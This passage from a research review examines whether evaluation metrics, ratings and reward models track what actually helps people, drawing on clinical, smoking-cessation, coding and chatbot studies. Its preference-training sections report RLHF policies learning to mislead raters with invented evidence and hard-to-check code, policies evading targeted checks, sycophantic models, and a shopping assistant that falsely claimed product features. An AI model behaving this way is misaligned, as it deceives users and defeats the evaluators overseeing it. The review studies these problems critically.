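New human labels target the problem more directly, because people can judge the answers the policy writes now. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their reinforcement-learning curve. If a developer splits a distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model before each, the final gold reward rises by

b × d × log k

This is a calculation, not an experiment. It assumes a and b stay the same in every round, and it can't hold for very large k, since the gain would grow without limit. Wang and colleagues, in their study of reward-model edits, cite 2025 work in which over-optimisation persisted through repeated rounds. Fresh labels also can't correct the raters' own mistakes, such as rewarding flattery.

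Developers can also check a sample of answers during training and penalise those that a stronger judge finds overrated. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* reports that frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones when the expected penalty was the same. Checking random answers was as efficient per check as targeting suspicious ones. An early sign that policies learned to stay just below the threshold for a targeted check also favours random checks.

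### Early stopping

Stopping training at the peak would avoid most of the damage, but the proxy score doesn't show where the peak is. Yan and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest BLEURT score, which was the one that wrote hotel reviews. Wang and colleagues studied edits to a reward model and found that the original proxy's score changed by at most 0.02 standard deviations late in training, while gold reward changed enough to reverse the ranking of the edits. A KL penalty doesn't solve this problem. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although they warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

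Aouad and colleagues' theory gives a rough rule for how far to optimize. The best KL grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data justifies raising N in best-of-N by a factor of between about 1.4 and 2. The rule doesn't provide a starting value for N, because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts.

A developer therefore needs people, or a scorer with different flaws, to judge several checkpoints. With 400 human comparisons between a checkpoint and the starting policy, the margin of error on the win rate is about 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a collapse but not to find the exact peak. A checkpoint slightly off the peak is almost as good as the best one, because the curve is nearly flat there.

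## Do people prefer the texts that help them most?

Most tests of metrics and reward models treat human opinion as the right answer. Task-based evaluations can show whether people prefer the texts that best help them choose the right treatment, find the right object or give up smoking.

The few studies of this kind have found three problems. Readers may perform better with a format they like less. A metric or benchmark may fail to predict readers' performance, regardless of which text they prefer. A system that does well in a laboratory may make no difference in daily use. These problems need different solutions. For example, a metric that perfectly predicted readers' preferences would be no help if readers preferred the less useful text.

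### Graphs and summaries in intensive care

Monitors in a neonatal intensive care unit record each baby's heart rate, temperature, blood pressure and blood gases, and usually display them as line graphs. *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data* (Law, Freer and colleagues, 2005) tested whether staff would make better decisions from a written description of the data. Forty doctors and nurses were shown medical scenarios, half as graphs and half as text. Two experts had written the texts, which described about 40 minutes of readings without interpreting them. For each scenario, participants chose the actions they thought appropriate from a list of 18.

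Participants chose more of the appropriate actions when they read text than when they looked at graphs, and they were just as fast. Yet most said they preferred the graphs.

The same people preferred graphs, even though text helped them more. Familiarity may explain this, because staff used graphs on the ward every day. But participants compared text with graphs, so the result doesn't show how often people prefer the less useful of two texts, such as two summaries or two chatbot answers.

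Experts needed a lot of time to write these summaries, so a hospital could use them only if a computer did the writing. The BabyTalk project built a prototype for this, called BT-45. It filtered out false readings, looked for trends, worked out how events were related and put the result into words. In a follow-up experiment, van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues (2008), in *When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words*, compared BT-45's summaries with human summaries and graphs. They tested 35 staff on 24 scenarios from real patients, with eight scenarios in each format. The score for a scenario was

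score = share of appropriate actions chosen − share of inappropriate actions chosen

If two actions are appropriate and 13 are inappropriate, a nurse who chooses one appropriate action and two inappropriate ones scores 1/2 − 2/13, or about 0.35.

| Format | Average score | Average time to a correct first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 0.33 | 73 seconds |
| Summary by human experts | 0.39 | 77 seconds |
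| Summary by BT-45 | 0.34 | 79 seconds |

Staff again did better with human summaries than with graphs or BT-45's summaries. The differences in time were not significant. Van der Meulen and colleagues conclude that BT-45's summaries supported decisions at least as well as the graphs did. That is a little too strong. The margin of error on this comparison is roughly 0.07, so BT-45's summaries could have been somewhat worse than the graphs or somewhat better.

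The human summaries may also have had an unfair advantage. The three clinicians who wrote them also decided which actions counted as appropriate. They were told to avoid clinical interpretation, and a computer scientist checked the texts for it. But they still had to choose which changes to mention, and a writer who thinks a baby needs more oxygen will probably notice the readings that suggest it. The clinicians also left out false readings, such as a value that drops to zero when a probe falls off, while staff who saw the graphs had to recognise these for themselves.

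The second experiment didn't formally ask which format people liked, so it replicates the performance result but not the conflict between performance and preference. Some participants remarked that BT-45's descriptions seemed "awkward" or "inconsistent". If they had rated the texts, they would probably have ranked the human summaries first, in agreement with the decision scores.

A more recent comparison suggests that an LLM judge's preferences can also conflict with accuracy. Same, Mahamood and Kamath (RetroEval, *Proceedings of the 1st Symposium on Natural Language Generation Evaluations*, 2026) had LLMs write highlights of books from their descriptions and reviews. One system wrote them directly and the other worked in several steps. For highlights on broad themes, an LLM judge preferred the direct system in 65.9% of the pairs where it chose a winner. When the same judge checked the highlights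 against the sources, it classed 17.0% of the direct system's as hallucinations, compared with 11.6% of the other's. These results aren't evidence about human readers.

### A trial of letters to smokers

STOP was a program that wrote personalised letters encouraging people to give up smoking. Each smoker filled in a four-page questionnaire about their habits, their intentions and what they liked and disliked about smoking. STOP used the answers to put the smoker into one of seven categories, which determined the letter's main topics. It then chose passages to match particular answers, so a smoker who worried about gaining weight, for example, would get advice about that.

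Lennox, Osman and colleagues (2001), in *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters*, tested STOP on 2,553 smokers from six general practices in Aberdeen. They randomly assigned each smoker to receive a tailored letter, a standard letter or just a note of thanks. To make the standard letter, they ran STOP on a blank questionnaire and tidied up the result. Comparing the two letters therefore separated the effect of tailoring from the effect of getting a letter.

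After six months, 154 people said they had stopped smoking, but saliva tests confirmed only 89 of them. Lennox and colleagues counted everyone else as still smoking.

| | Tailored letter | Standard letter | Note of thanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed as having quit | 3.5% | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| Remembered a letter about quitting | 64% | 46% | 21% |
| Kept the letter | 29% | 19% | not applicable |

In STOP, more people remembered and kept the tailored letters, but there was no sign that these letters helped more people quit. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the letter was useful and relevant, so their stated opinions agreed with the quit rates, but their attention to the letters did not. STOP is therefore weaker evidence of a gap between preference and performance than it first seems, but it is stronger evidence against treating engagement as a sign of benefit.

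The saliva tests matter because an outcome measure can also be invalid. Two earlier studies of computer-written letters reported quit rates of 19% and 25%, but they relied on smokers' own reports and excluded dropouts from the calculation. One of them also based its success rate on light smokers who already intended to quit. Lennox and colleagues estimate that these methods would have raised their own quit rate to 20% or more.

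The quit rates also don't reveal why tailoring failed. Reiter, Robertson and colleagues, in *Using a Randomised Controlled Clinical Trial to Evaluate an NLG System*, consider four explanations:

- A letter from a doctor's practice may have the same effect whatever it contains.
- Useful tailoring may require more knowledge of the smoker than a questionnaire can provide.
- STOP's rules for tailoring may have been wrong.
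- Tailoring may have helped some smokers, but too few for the trial to detect.

Readers' comments support the third explanation. Their most common complaint about the content was too little practical advice on how to stop. Every standard letter had this advice, but only about a third of the tailored letters did, because STOP followed a theory of behaviour change that reserved it for certain smokers. The tailoring may therefore have removed the most useful part of the letter. Readers' opinions were much more helpful than the quit rates for working out what to fix, although they were a poor substitute for the trial.

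### Similarity scores and a picture-finding task

The problem with metrics is easier to study when the task takes only a few seconds. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation* (Belz and Gatt, 2008) used a task in which people identify one object among several from a description of its properties, such as a chair's colour and size. Fifteen systems chose which properties to mention. In each of two experiments, 30 people read the descriptions and clicked on the picture they thought each one described.

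Belz and Gatt then compared people's performance with scores from metrics that measure how closely a description resembles one written by a human. The table shows correlations from the second experiment, in which participants read the description before they saw the pictures. NIST is a version of BLEU that gives more credit for rare word sequences, ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word sequences, and Dice compares the chosen properties instead of the words. A useful metric should have negative correlations, because better descriptions should take less time and cause fewer errors.

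| Metric | Reading time | Time to find the object | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0.04 | −0.08 |
| NIST | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.05 | −0.33 | −0.36 |
| Dice | 0.12 | −0.28 | −0.39 |

The only statistically significant figure, 0.54 for NIST, is in the wrong direction because higher-scoring descriptions took longer to read. The metrics agreed well with each other (BLEU and Dice had a correlation of 0.89), but this was not evidence that they measured usefulness.

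Much of this result, which Belz and Gatt call unambiguous, depends on one system, IS-FBN. It scored highest on all four metrics, yet people took longest to read its descriptions and to find the object. Without IS-FBN, the correlation between NIST and reading time falls from 0.54 to about 0.02. ROUGE-2's correlation with the time to find the object strengthens from −0.33 to about −0.71, which would make it a fairly useful metric. Also removing the lowest-scoring system weakens that correlation to about −0.42.

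IS-FBN shouldn't be ignored, because it is a serious mistake for a metric to score the hardest descriptions highest. But 15 systems are too few to show whether these metrics are useless in general or only fail on some kinds of description. The errors are even less informative, because every description was specific enough to identify the right object and the systems didn't differ significantly in how often people clicked on the wrong one. The error rates in the two experiments weren't significantly correlated either.

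A rule that researchers had proposed for good descriptions did no better than the metrics. The rule was to mention as few properties as possible while still identifying the object. The system IS-FBS always followed it, but its readers had the highest error rate (7.3%) and were almost as slow to find the object as IS-FBN's readers. Details that aren't needed to identify an object may still help people find it.

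### Medical chatbots with and without users

LLMs score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether LLMs are also ready to advise patients. They recruited 1,298 people in the UK, who each read a medical scenario and imagined experiencing it at home. In one scenario, a student suddenly gets a severe headache during a night out. Participants had to list the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

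Doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, and a separate group listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the LLMs.

| LLM | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one to the user | Chose the right action alone |
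|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In each group that used an LLM, fewer than 34.5% of participants named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right action. The control group chose the right action about as often and named a relevant condition significantly more often.

Information was lost both from user to LLM and from LLM to user. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the user's first message lacked some of the information the LLM needed, and only seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of all conversations, but participants included one in their final answers only about half as often.

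The LLMs' answers were also part of the problem. On average, the LLMs suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and users had no easy way to tell which. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than choosing at random from the LLMs' suggestions. The LLMs were also inconsistent. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and the LLM told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

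Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They gave the LLMs exam questions on the same medical topics. The exam scores were higher than the participants' scores in 26 of 30 combinations of LLM and scenario, and the two were largely uncorrelated. Tests in which an LLM played the patient were also a poor guide, because their results varied less than the human ones and correlated only weakly with them.

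Reward-model benchmarks have the same limitation. Even when the prompts come from real users, each item ends with the answer, so the benchmark can't show whether the user would have understood the advice, or whether a question from the chatbot would have uncovered a symptom the user hadn't mentioned.

The three LLMs are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. But a lack of medical knowledge can't explain the gap, because the same LLMs did far better without users. Users' expertise doesn't necessarily close it either. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists who used AI read chest X-rays no better than those who didn't, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. The researchers recommend testing medical chatbots with real users before releasing them to the public.

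### From the laboratory to the workplace

Bean and colleagues' participants were real users, but they weren't ill. They worked from a written list of symptoms, without pain, fear or family members to influence their decisions. The doctors and nurses who tested BT-45 sat in a quiet room near the ward and couldn't examine the babies. On the ward, they could have looked at the baby whenever a summary was unclear, which might have made a good summary less valuable. Van der Meulen and colleagues note that hospitals had already introduced computer displays of trends in patients' readings without necessarily improving care.

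In *Solving the Task but Not the Problem*, Braun (2026) studied a system that helped customer-support staff deal with emails. The system scored well on standard tests of its output, but the average time staff spent on each email did not measurably improve after it was introduced.

A system can be accurate and still save little time if it does only a small part of the job. Suppose an employee spends five minutes on an email, including 15 seconds choosing its category. Software that chose the category perfectly would save at most 5% of that time, and less if the employee checked its choice. The software would deserve a high score for accuracy, but its developers would have chosen the wrong task to automate.

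A before-and-after study can also miss a real benefit. If customers' questions became more complicated in the same months, the extra work could cancel out the time saved. Randomly assigning some emails or employees to the new system would avoid this, because any change in the questions would affect both groups.

In STOP, smokers received the letters by post and the researchers measured whether they quit, so the results don't have to be extrapolated from the laboratory to daily life. They are direct evidence about sending such letters to smokers in Aberdeen, but not about other places or other kinds of message.

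### The case for ratings

The STOP trial took 20 months and cost about £75,000, or roughly £30 per smoker, but was still too small to settle the question. Lennox and colleagues had expected 8% of the control group to quit and designed the trial to detect an increase to 13%. The actual quit rates were so low that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two letters runs from 2.7 points in favour of the standard letter to 1.0 point in favour of the tailored one.

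An advantage of one percentage point would be worth having, since letters cost so little to send. The standard letter cost about £89 for each additional person who quit. But a trial would need about 6,000 smokers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3.5% to 4.5%. At £30 per smoker, comparing just the two letters would cost about £360,000. The STOP trial rules out the five-point improvement its designers had hoped for, but it can't show that tailoring has no effect.

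Sometimes a larger study is impossible because there aren't enough suitable people. The BT-45 experiment, for example, had already used every junior and senior doctor in the unit. In *Extrinsic versus intrinsic evaluation of natural language generation for spoken dialogue systems*, Hastie, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues point out that task-based studies are very costly when the aim is to test one component of a larger system, so they ask whether such studies add anything to ordinary measures of text quality.

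Ratings can also be collected in a more realistic setting than a task-based study can safely use. BT-Nurse, a later BabyTalk system, summarised a baby's condition for nurses starting a shift. Reiter reports that 54 nurses took part in 165 trials on the ward, with a research nurse first checking each summary for anything that might harm a patient. The nurses judged 90% of the summaries understandable, 70% accurate and 60% helpful. Their comments revealed software bugs, and many wanted more information. The study didn't compare the summaries with other texts or measure whether the babies received better care. But the nurses were judging information about babies who were on the ward at the time, while the people who tested BT-45 worked from old records.

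Reiter calls ratings "often a sensible approach" but considers task-based evaluation the best method, though a difficult one. Ratings are especially useful early in development, when there may be a dozen versions to compare. The STOP team also asked smokers and experts which of two letters was better, and the answers suggested that older people preferred a more formal style. Reiter and colleagues thought such small studies were worth doing alongside the trial, but not instead of it.

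However, the cost of the STOP trial isn't typical of task-based studies. It needed thousands of people because so few smokers quit and each person's result was only a yes or a no. Earlier studies of how well people performed tasks with generated texts used 10 to 30 participants. Researchers can also choose an outcome that varies more. In another study that Reiter describes, doctors listened to a consultation and corrected a computer's draft of the medical note. The corrections took 136 seconds on average, which was less time than writing the note from scratch but still a large part of a ten-minute appointment. The drafts contained an average of 3.9 incorrect statements and 6.6 omissions, so the study measured both the correction time and its likely cause.

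### Measuring real-world impact

Despite these cheaper options, researchers rarely find out whether a system helps the people who use it. In *Future of NLG evaluation*, Reiter argues for more impact evaluation, which measures how a deployed system changes the outcomes its users care about. He calls it "incredibly rare" in language-processing research and suggests this is because it takes more time, money and planning than running a benchmark. He also argues that benchmark scores quickly become outdated as new models appear, and most users don't care about small differences in scores.

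The second argument is stronger than the first. Impact studies date quickly too, as the LLMs in Bean and colleagues' trial show. But these studies can reveal problems that outlast a particular model, such as users leaving out important symptoms.

Failed systems may also be missing from the published evidence. *Lessons from a failure*, a 2003 paper on STOP, notes that AI papers rarely present negative results, unlike papers in medicine. If researchers mainly publish task-based studies of systems that worked, the published studies will make generated texts look more useful than they are.

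Reiter expects most studies in 2036 to still use simpler, cheaper methods than impact evaluation. A few impact studies could still show which of those methods to trust, much as medical researchers validate a surrogate endpoint. This requires outcomes for many systems, because a trial of one system can't show whether higher ratings go with better results. Fifteen trials like STOP would cost too much, but Belz and Gatt could compare 15 systems with 30 people per experiment because each decision took seconds. If they had also asked people to rate the descriptions, they could have tested preferences against performance, as they did for the metrics.

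## Does training on preferences serve the people who gave them?

The intensive-care staff who preferred graphs made better decisions with text. Training can widen such a gap between what people prefer and what helps them, because a policy earns reward for any answer that raters approve of, including a wrong one. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct ones and 45% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 67.5%. The policy can raise that rate to 72% by getting 60% of its answers right, or by making its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 54% of them, with no gain in accuracy. A reward model that reproduces the raters' approvals gives the same average reward in both cases.

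### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested which of these happens by training policies with PPO on two tasks. In the first, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The team tried two reward models for this task, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. In the second, the policy wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem and was rewarded for passing the two simplest of the problem's tests. The team chose this reward because human raters in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests of their own.

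Human raters then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. Students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
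|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, the raters did worse than chance after the policy was trained. The trained policies invented more plausible evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. One of these programs passed every test the rater wrote but 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained policy's program. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the policies misled raters far less.

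The question-answering results depend heavily on the set-up. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the training program had cut each story to less than a tenth of its usual length. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models weren't given the story at all, so they couldn't assess whether an answer was right.

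Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so shortening the stories explains most of the difference between the two set-ups.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes the original team's reply. The team argues that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check it. The second argument is only partly convincing, because the raters in the experiment had the story and three minutes to search it. But the critics reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human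 study. The truncation was milder in the programming task, where it affected about a third of the problem descriptions.

The experiments support the claim that if the reward can't detect errors, training can make a policy more convincing without making it more accurate, and raters paid to find the errors will miss many of them. The experiments don't show how often the reward in ordinary training can't detect errors.

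### Sycophancy in preference data

Sycophancy is seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five chatbots tested. When a user questioned its answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

To see whether human preferences encourage this, the team had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF for 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user, then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance. The raters therefore favored agreement modestly, but did not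 prefer falsehoods in general.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually beat the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the team had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

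Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to other people's misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes probably came from failing to recognise falsehoods rather than from enjoying being agreed with. More votes of the same kind may not fix these mistakes.

Optimising against this reward model with best-of-N reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured, while optimising with reinforcement learning increased some kinds. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Dropping a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. Post-training usually starts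 with imitating example answers, so this result doesn't show that preferences are the main cause.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

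The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its assessment early, outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions and released it. The trial may have measured approval accurately, but it couldn't reveal the sycophancy, because sycophancy can itself win approval.

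OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before each release and block a model over its behaviour even when user trials look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, the company also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people soon regret, but a user can remain satisfied for months with flattery that does them no good.

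### Approval compared with results

Programming is a good place to compare approval with benefit, because researchers can time the work and test the result. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave 243 programmers 35 minutes to complete as many tasks as they could. Some had no AI help, and the others had one of seven LLMs, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. Programmers without AI help took 400 seconds per task on average.

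| LLM | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Helpfulness rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama 34B | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |

Programmers liked the larger CodeLlama less than the smaller one, although it seems to have saved them more time. The larger model's chat replies took about ten seconds, twice as long as the others', and many people complained that its suggestions ignored the rest of their code. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences don't correlate with performance. Three kinds of model are too few to support that conclusion, since GPT-3.5 came first on every measure and only the two CodeLlamas swapped places. The difference in acceptance between those two was also not statistically significant. The study does show that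 slow replies or irritating suggestions can lower approval without slowing people down much.

Standard coding tests were a better guide, though a limited one. The larger CodeLlama scored 19% higher than the smaller one on such a test, and people using it in chat finished tasks 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger CodeLlama, but its users were only 8% faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

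Research on sycophancy has seldom included this kind of comparison. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that this research doesn't measure how people perceive sycophantic answers. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured people's perceptions of four versions of one chatbot that differed only in their instructions. In the study, 200 people discussed policy questions with the chatbot and 198 others used its feedback to revise emails. The study also tested how often each version still gave the right answer to a factual question after a user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one.

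| Instructions | Accuracy after pushback | Satisfaction compared with the first version (5-point scale) | Average gain in email score (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | – | 0.34 |
| None | 59.6% | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Be mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Be strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | 0.24 |

People were least satisfied with the most accurate version and also found it less respectful. The emails, which an LLM graded, were about equally good in all four groups. But the satisfaction ratings came from the policy discussions, which had no right answer, so they don't show that people prefer pleasant falsehoods to the truth. The accurate version may just have disagreed in a colder tone. Extra sycophancy didn't raise satisfaction above that of the version with no instructions, so it seems that beyond some point, more agreement doesn't win more approval.

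Other studies also find a gap between what people prefer and what serves them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), users were most satisfied with genuine answers, less with made-up ones and least with refusals. A policy trained on such ratings would learn to make up an answer when it lacks a genuine one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% of participants chose a sycophantic chatbot over a neutral and a challenging one. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot reported slightly less satisfaction with their real social lives than those who had used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

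People sometimes give higher ratings to the kind of AI help that benefits them more. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) compares two kinds of AI help with writing about gratitude. Writing together with the AI improved users' mood more than getting an outline or prompts from it, and users also rated it higher. But engagement with the AI was more consistently related to users' opinion of the interface than to changes in their well-being.

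### Where preference training has helped

Most evidence that preference training makes models more useful comes from asking raters which answers they prefer. In OpenAI's summarisation work, for example, raters favoured the trained model's summaries until the policy over-optimised against the reward model. Such ratings can't show whether the answers people prefer are also more useful to them.

Tests with known answers are more independent. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's rerun used the correct answers to measure the rise from 49% to 72%, which came from a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. In the RewardBench 2 study, PPO with well-matched reward models also raised a policy's scores on standard tests. Training on preferences can therefore make a policy right more often, at least when the policy has the information it needs. But the trial of medical chatbots showed that a model capable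 of giving the right answer can still fail to help its user. The missing experiment would randomly assign people to use a version of the same model from before or after preference training, and compare what they achieve.

### Feedback after the outcome

Asking people for their preferences later can bring those preferences closer to what benefits them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that had access to the features of three products, while the customer couldn't see those features. An LLM played the customer during training. It gave feedback on one assistant right after the conversation, and on the other only after finding out whether the purchase met its requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television.

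The team then tested both assistants with 200 real people. Each outcome scored −1 if the product failed the requirement and 0 if the person bought nothing. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8.

| Result with real people | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
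|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Both assistants learned from a simulated customer's preferences, but one was trained on feedback given immediately and the other on feedback given later. They would have scored the same on an ordinary preference test, even though the one trained on immediate feedback had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The training differed only in when the customer gave feedback, so the harm came from the timing.

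A simulated outcome can work even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the assistant can't improve the outcome by describing the product more favourably. But shopping is an easy case, because a program can check whether a television has 8K resolution. No simulator can reliably tell whether a particular person will follow medical advice and recover. Real outcomes avoid that problem, but they arrive late and many users never report them.

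Some delayed signals are easy to collect. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted code was still in the program 15, 30 and 60 seconds later, since programmers often accept a suggestion just to read it and then delete it. The larger CodeLlama did better than the smaller one on this measure, and it also saved programmers more time.

### Benchmarks without outcomes

No reward-model benchmark appears to label answers by what users later achieved. RewardBench 2, PPE, RM-Bench and *DeepResearch RewardBench* all assign their labels before anyone has acted on the answer. Tests of code come closest, but they record whether a program works, not whether it helped someone finish a job.

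Labelling pairs of answers by outcome would take a huge number of people. A user who has solved a problem with answer A can't then test answer B on the same problem, so each answer needs its own group of users. If 60% of people succeed with A and 50% with B, researchers need nearly 400 people per answer for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A benchmark of 1,000 such pairs would need almost 800,000 people.

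Comparing whole policies is more realistic. Researchers could randomly assign a few hundred users to each policy, record how those users did, and check whether the reward model gives the higher average score to the policy whose users did better. This would be a system-level test, so it couldn't show whether the reward model scores individual answers correctly.

### Better-equipped raters and small task studies

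Extra time helps raters only if they can use it to find the errors. Wen and colleagues took their correct answers to the story questions from readers with no time limit, so careful reading can work. But the students judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained policy's work and wrote slightly more tests, and still made more mistakes in judging it. The full test suites, averaging 34 tests per problem, caught the errors the students missed. Software that writes harder tests would probably help such raters more than a few extra minutes.

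Changing the reward model's instructions takes even less work. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before each conversation the Claude 2 reward model scored, and best-of-N then picked less sycophantic answers. Without the request, on the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer from 4,096 candidates about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer.

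Developers could also check a preference signal against a small task study before they train on it. To check thumbs-up ratings, for example, they could give people problems with checkable solutions and compare the ratings from those who succeed and those who fail. If 80% of those who succeed and 70% of those who fail give a thumbs-up, about 300 people in each group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But the signal is weak, and a policy could get most of the available approval without helping anyone.

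Such studies can be affordable. *The RealHumanEval* paid its 243 programmers about $3,600 in total, in gift cards. But with roughly 30 people per condition, the margin of error on the difference in time between two conditions was about 77 seconds, as large as the biggest time saving in the study. Halving that margin would take four times as many people.

Developers would also have to repeat the check as training changes the policy. Liang and colleagues found that people's first ratings of an assistant trained on later feedback were related to how good their purchases were. They detected no such relation for an assistant trained on immediate ratings.

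## Would a repeated human evaluation give the same result?

Researchers test metrics, LLM judges and reward models against human judgements. High agreement with those judgements may mean little if a second group of people would have judged the same texts differently. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, which also describes the early stages of ReproHum, a project in which laboratories in several countries set out to repeat published human evaluations.

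### Experiments that nobody could repeat

To find experiments to repeat, the team first searched a leading language-processing conference and journal for papers from 2018 to 2022 that contained the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants". They left out experiments that needed specialists such as doctors or would cost more than $2,000 in rater payments, then wrote to the researchers who had run the rest.

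| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 177 |
| Reported a suitable human evaluation | 116 |
| Author replied | 45 |
| Author supplied the basic details | 20 |
| All the necessary details were clear | 15 |

Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers came with enough public information for another team to repeat the experiment. In 59 papers, it was unclear how many people had taken part. Many authors who replied couldn't help either, most often because they had been graduate students who had since moved on and hadn't kept the files. Some company researchers couldn't share theirs for business reasons.

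The last row of the table is 13% of the suitable papers, which may be too low because some of the 71 authors who never replied may still have had their files. But the 5% figure doesn't depend on replies. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) checked another 20 random papers and again found the system outputs and the raters' interface for only 5%.

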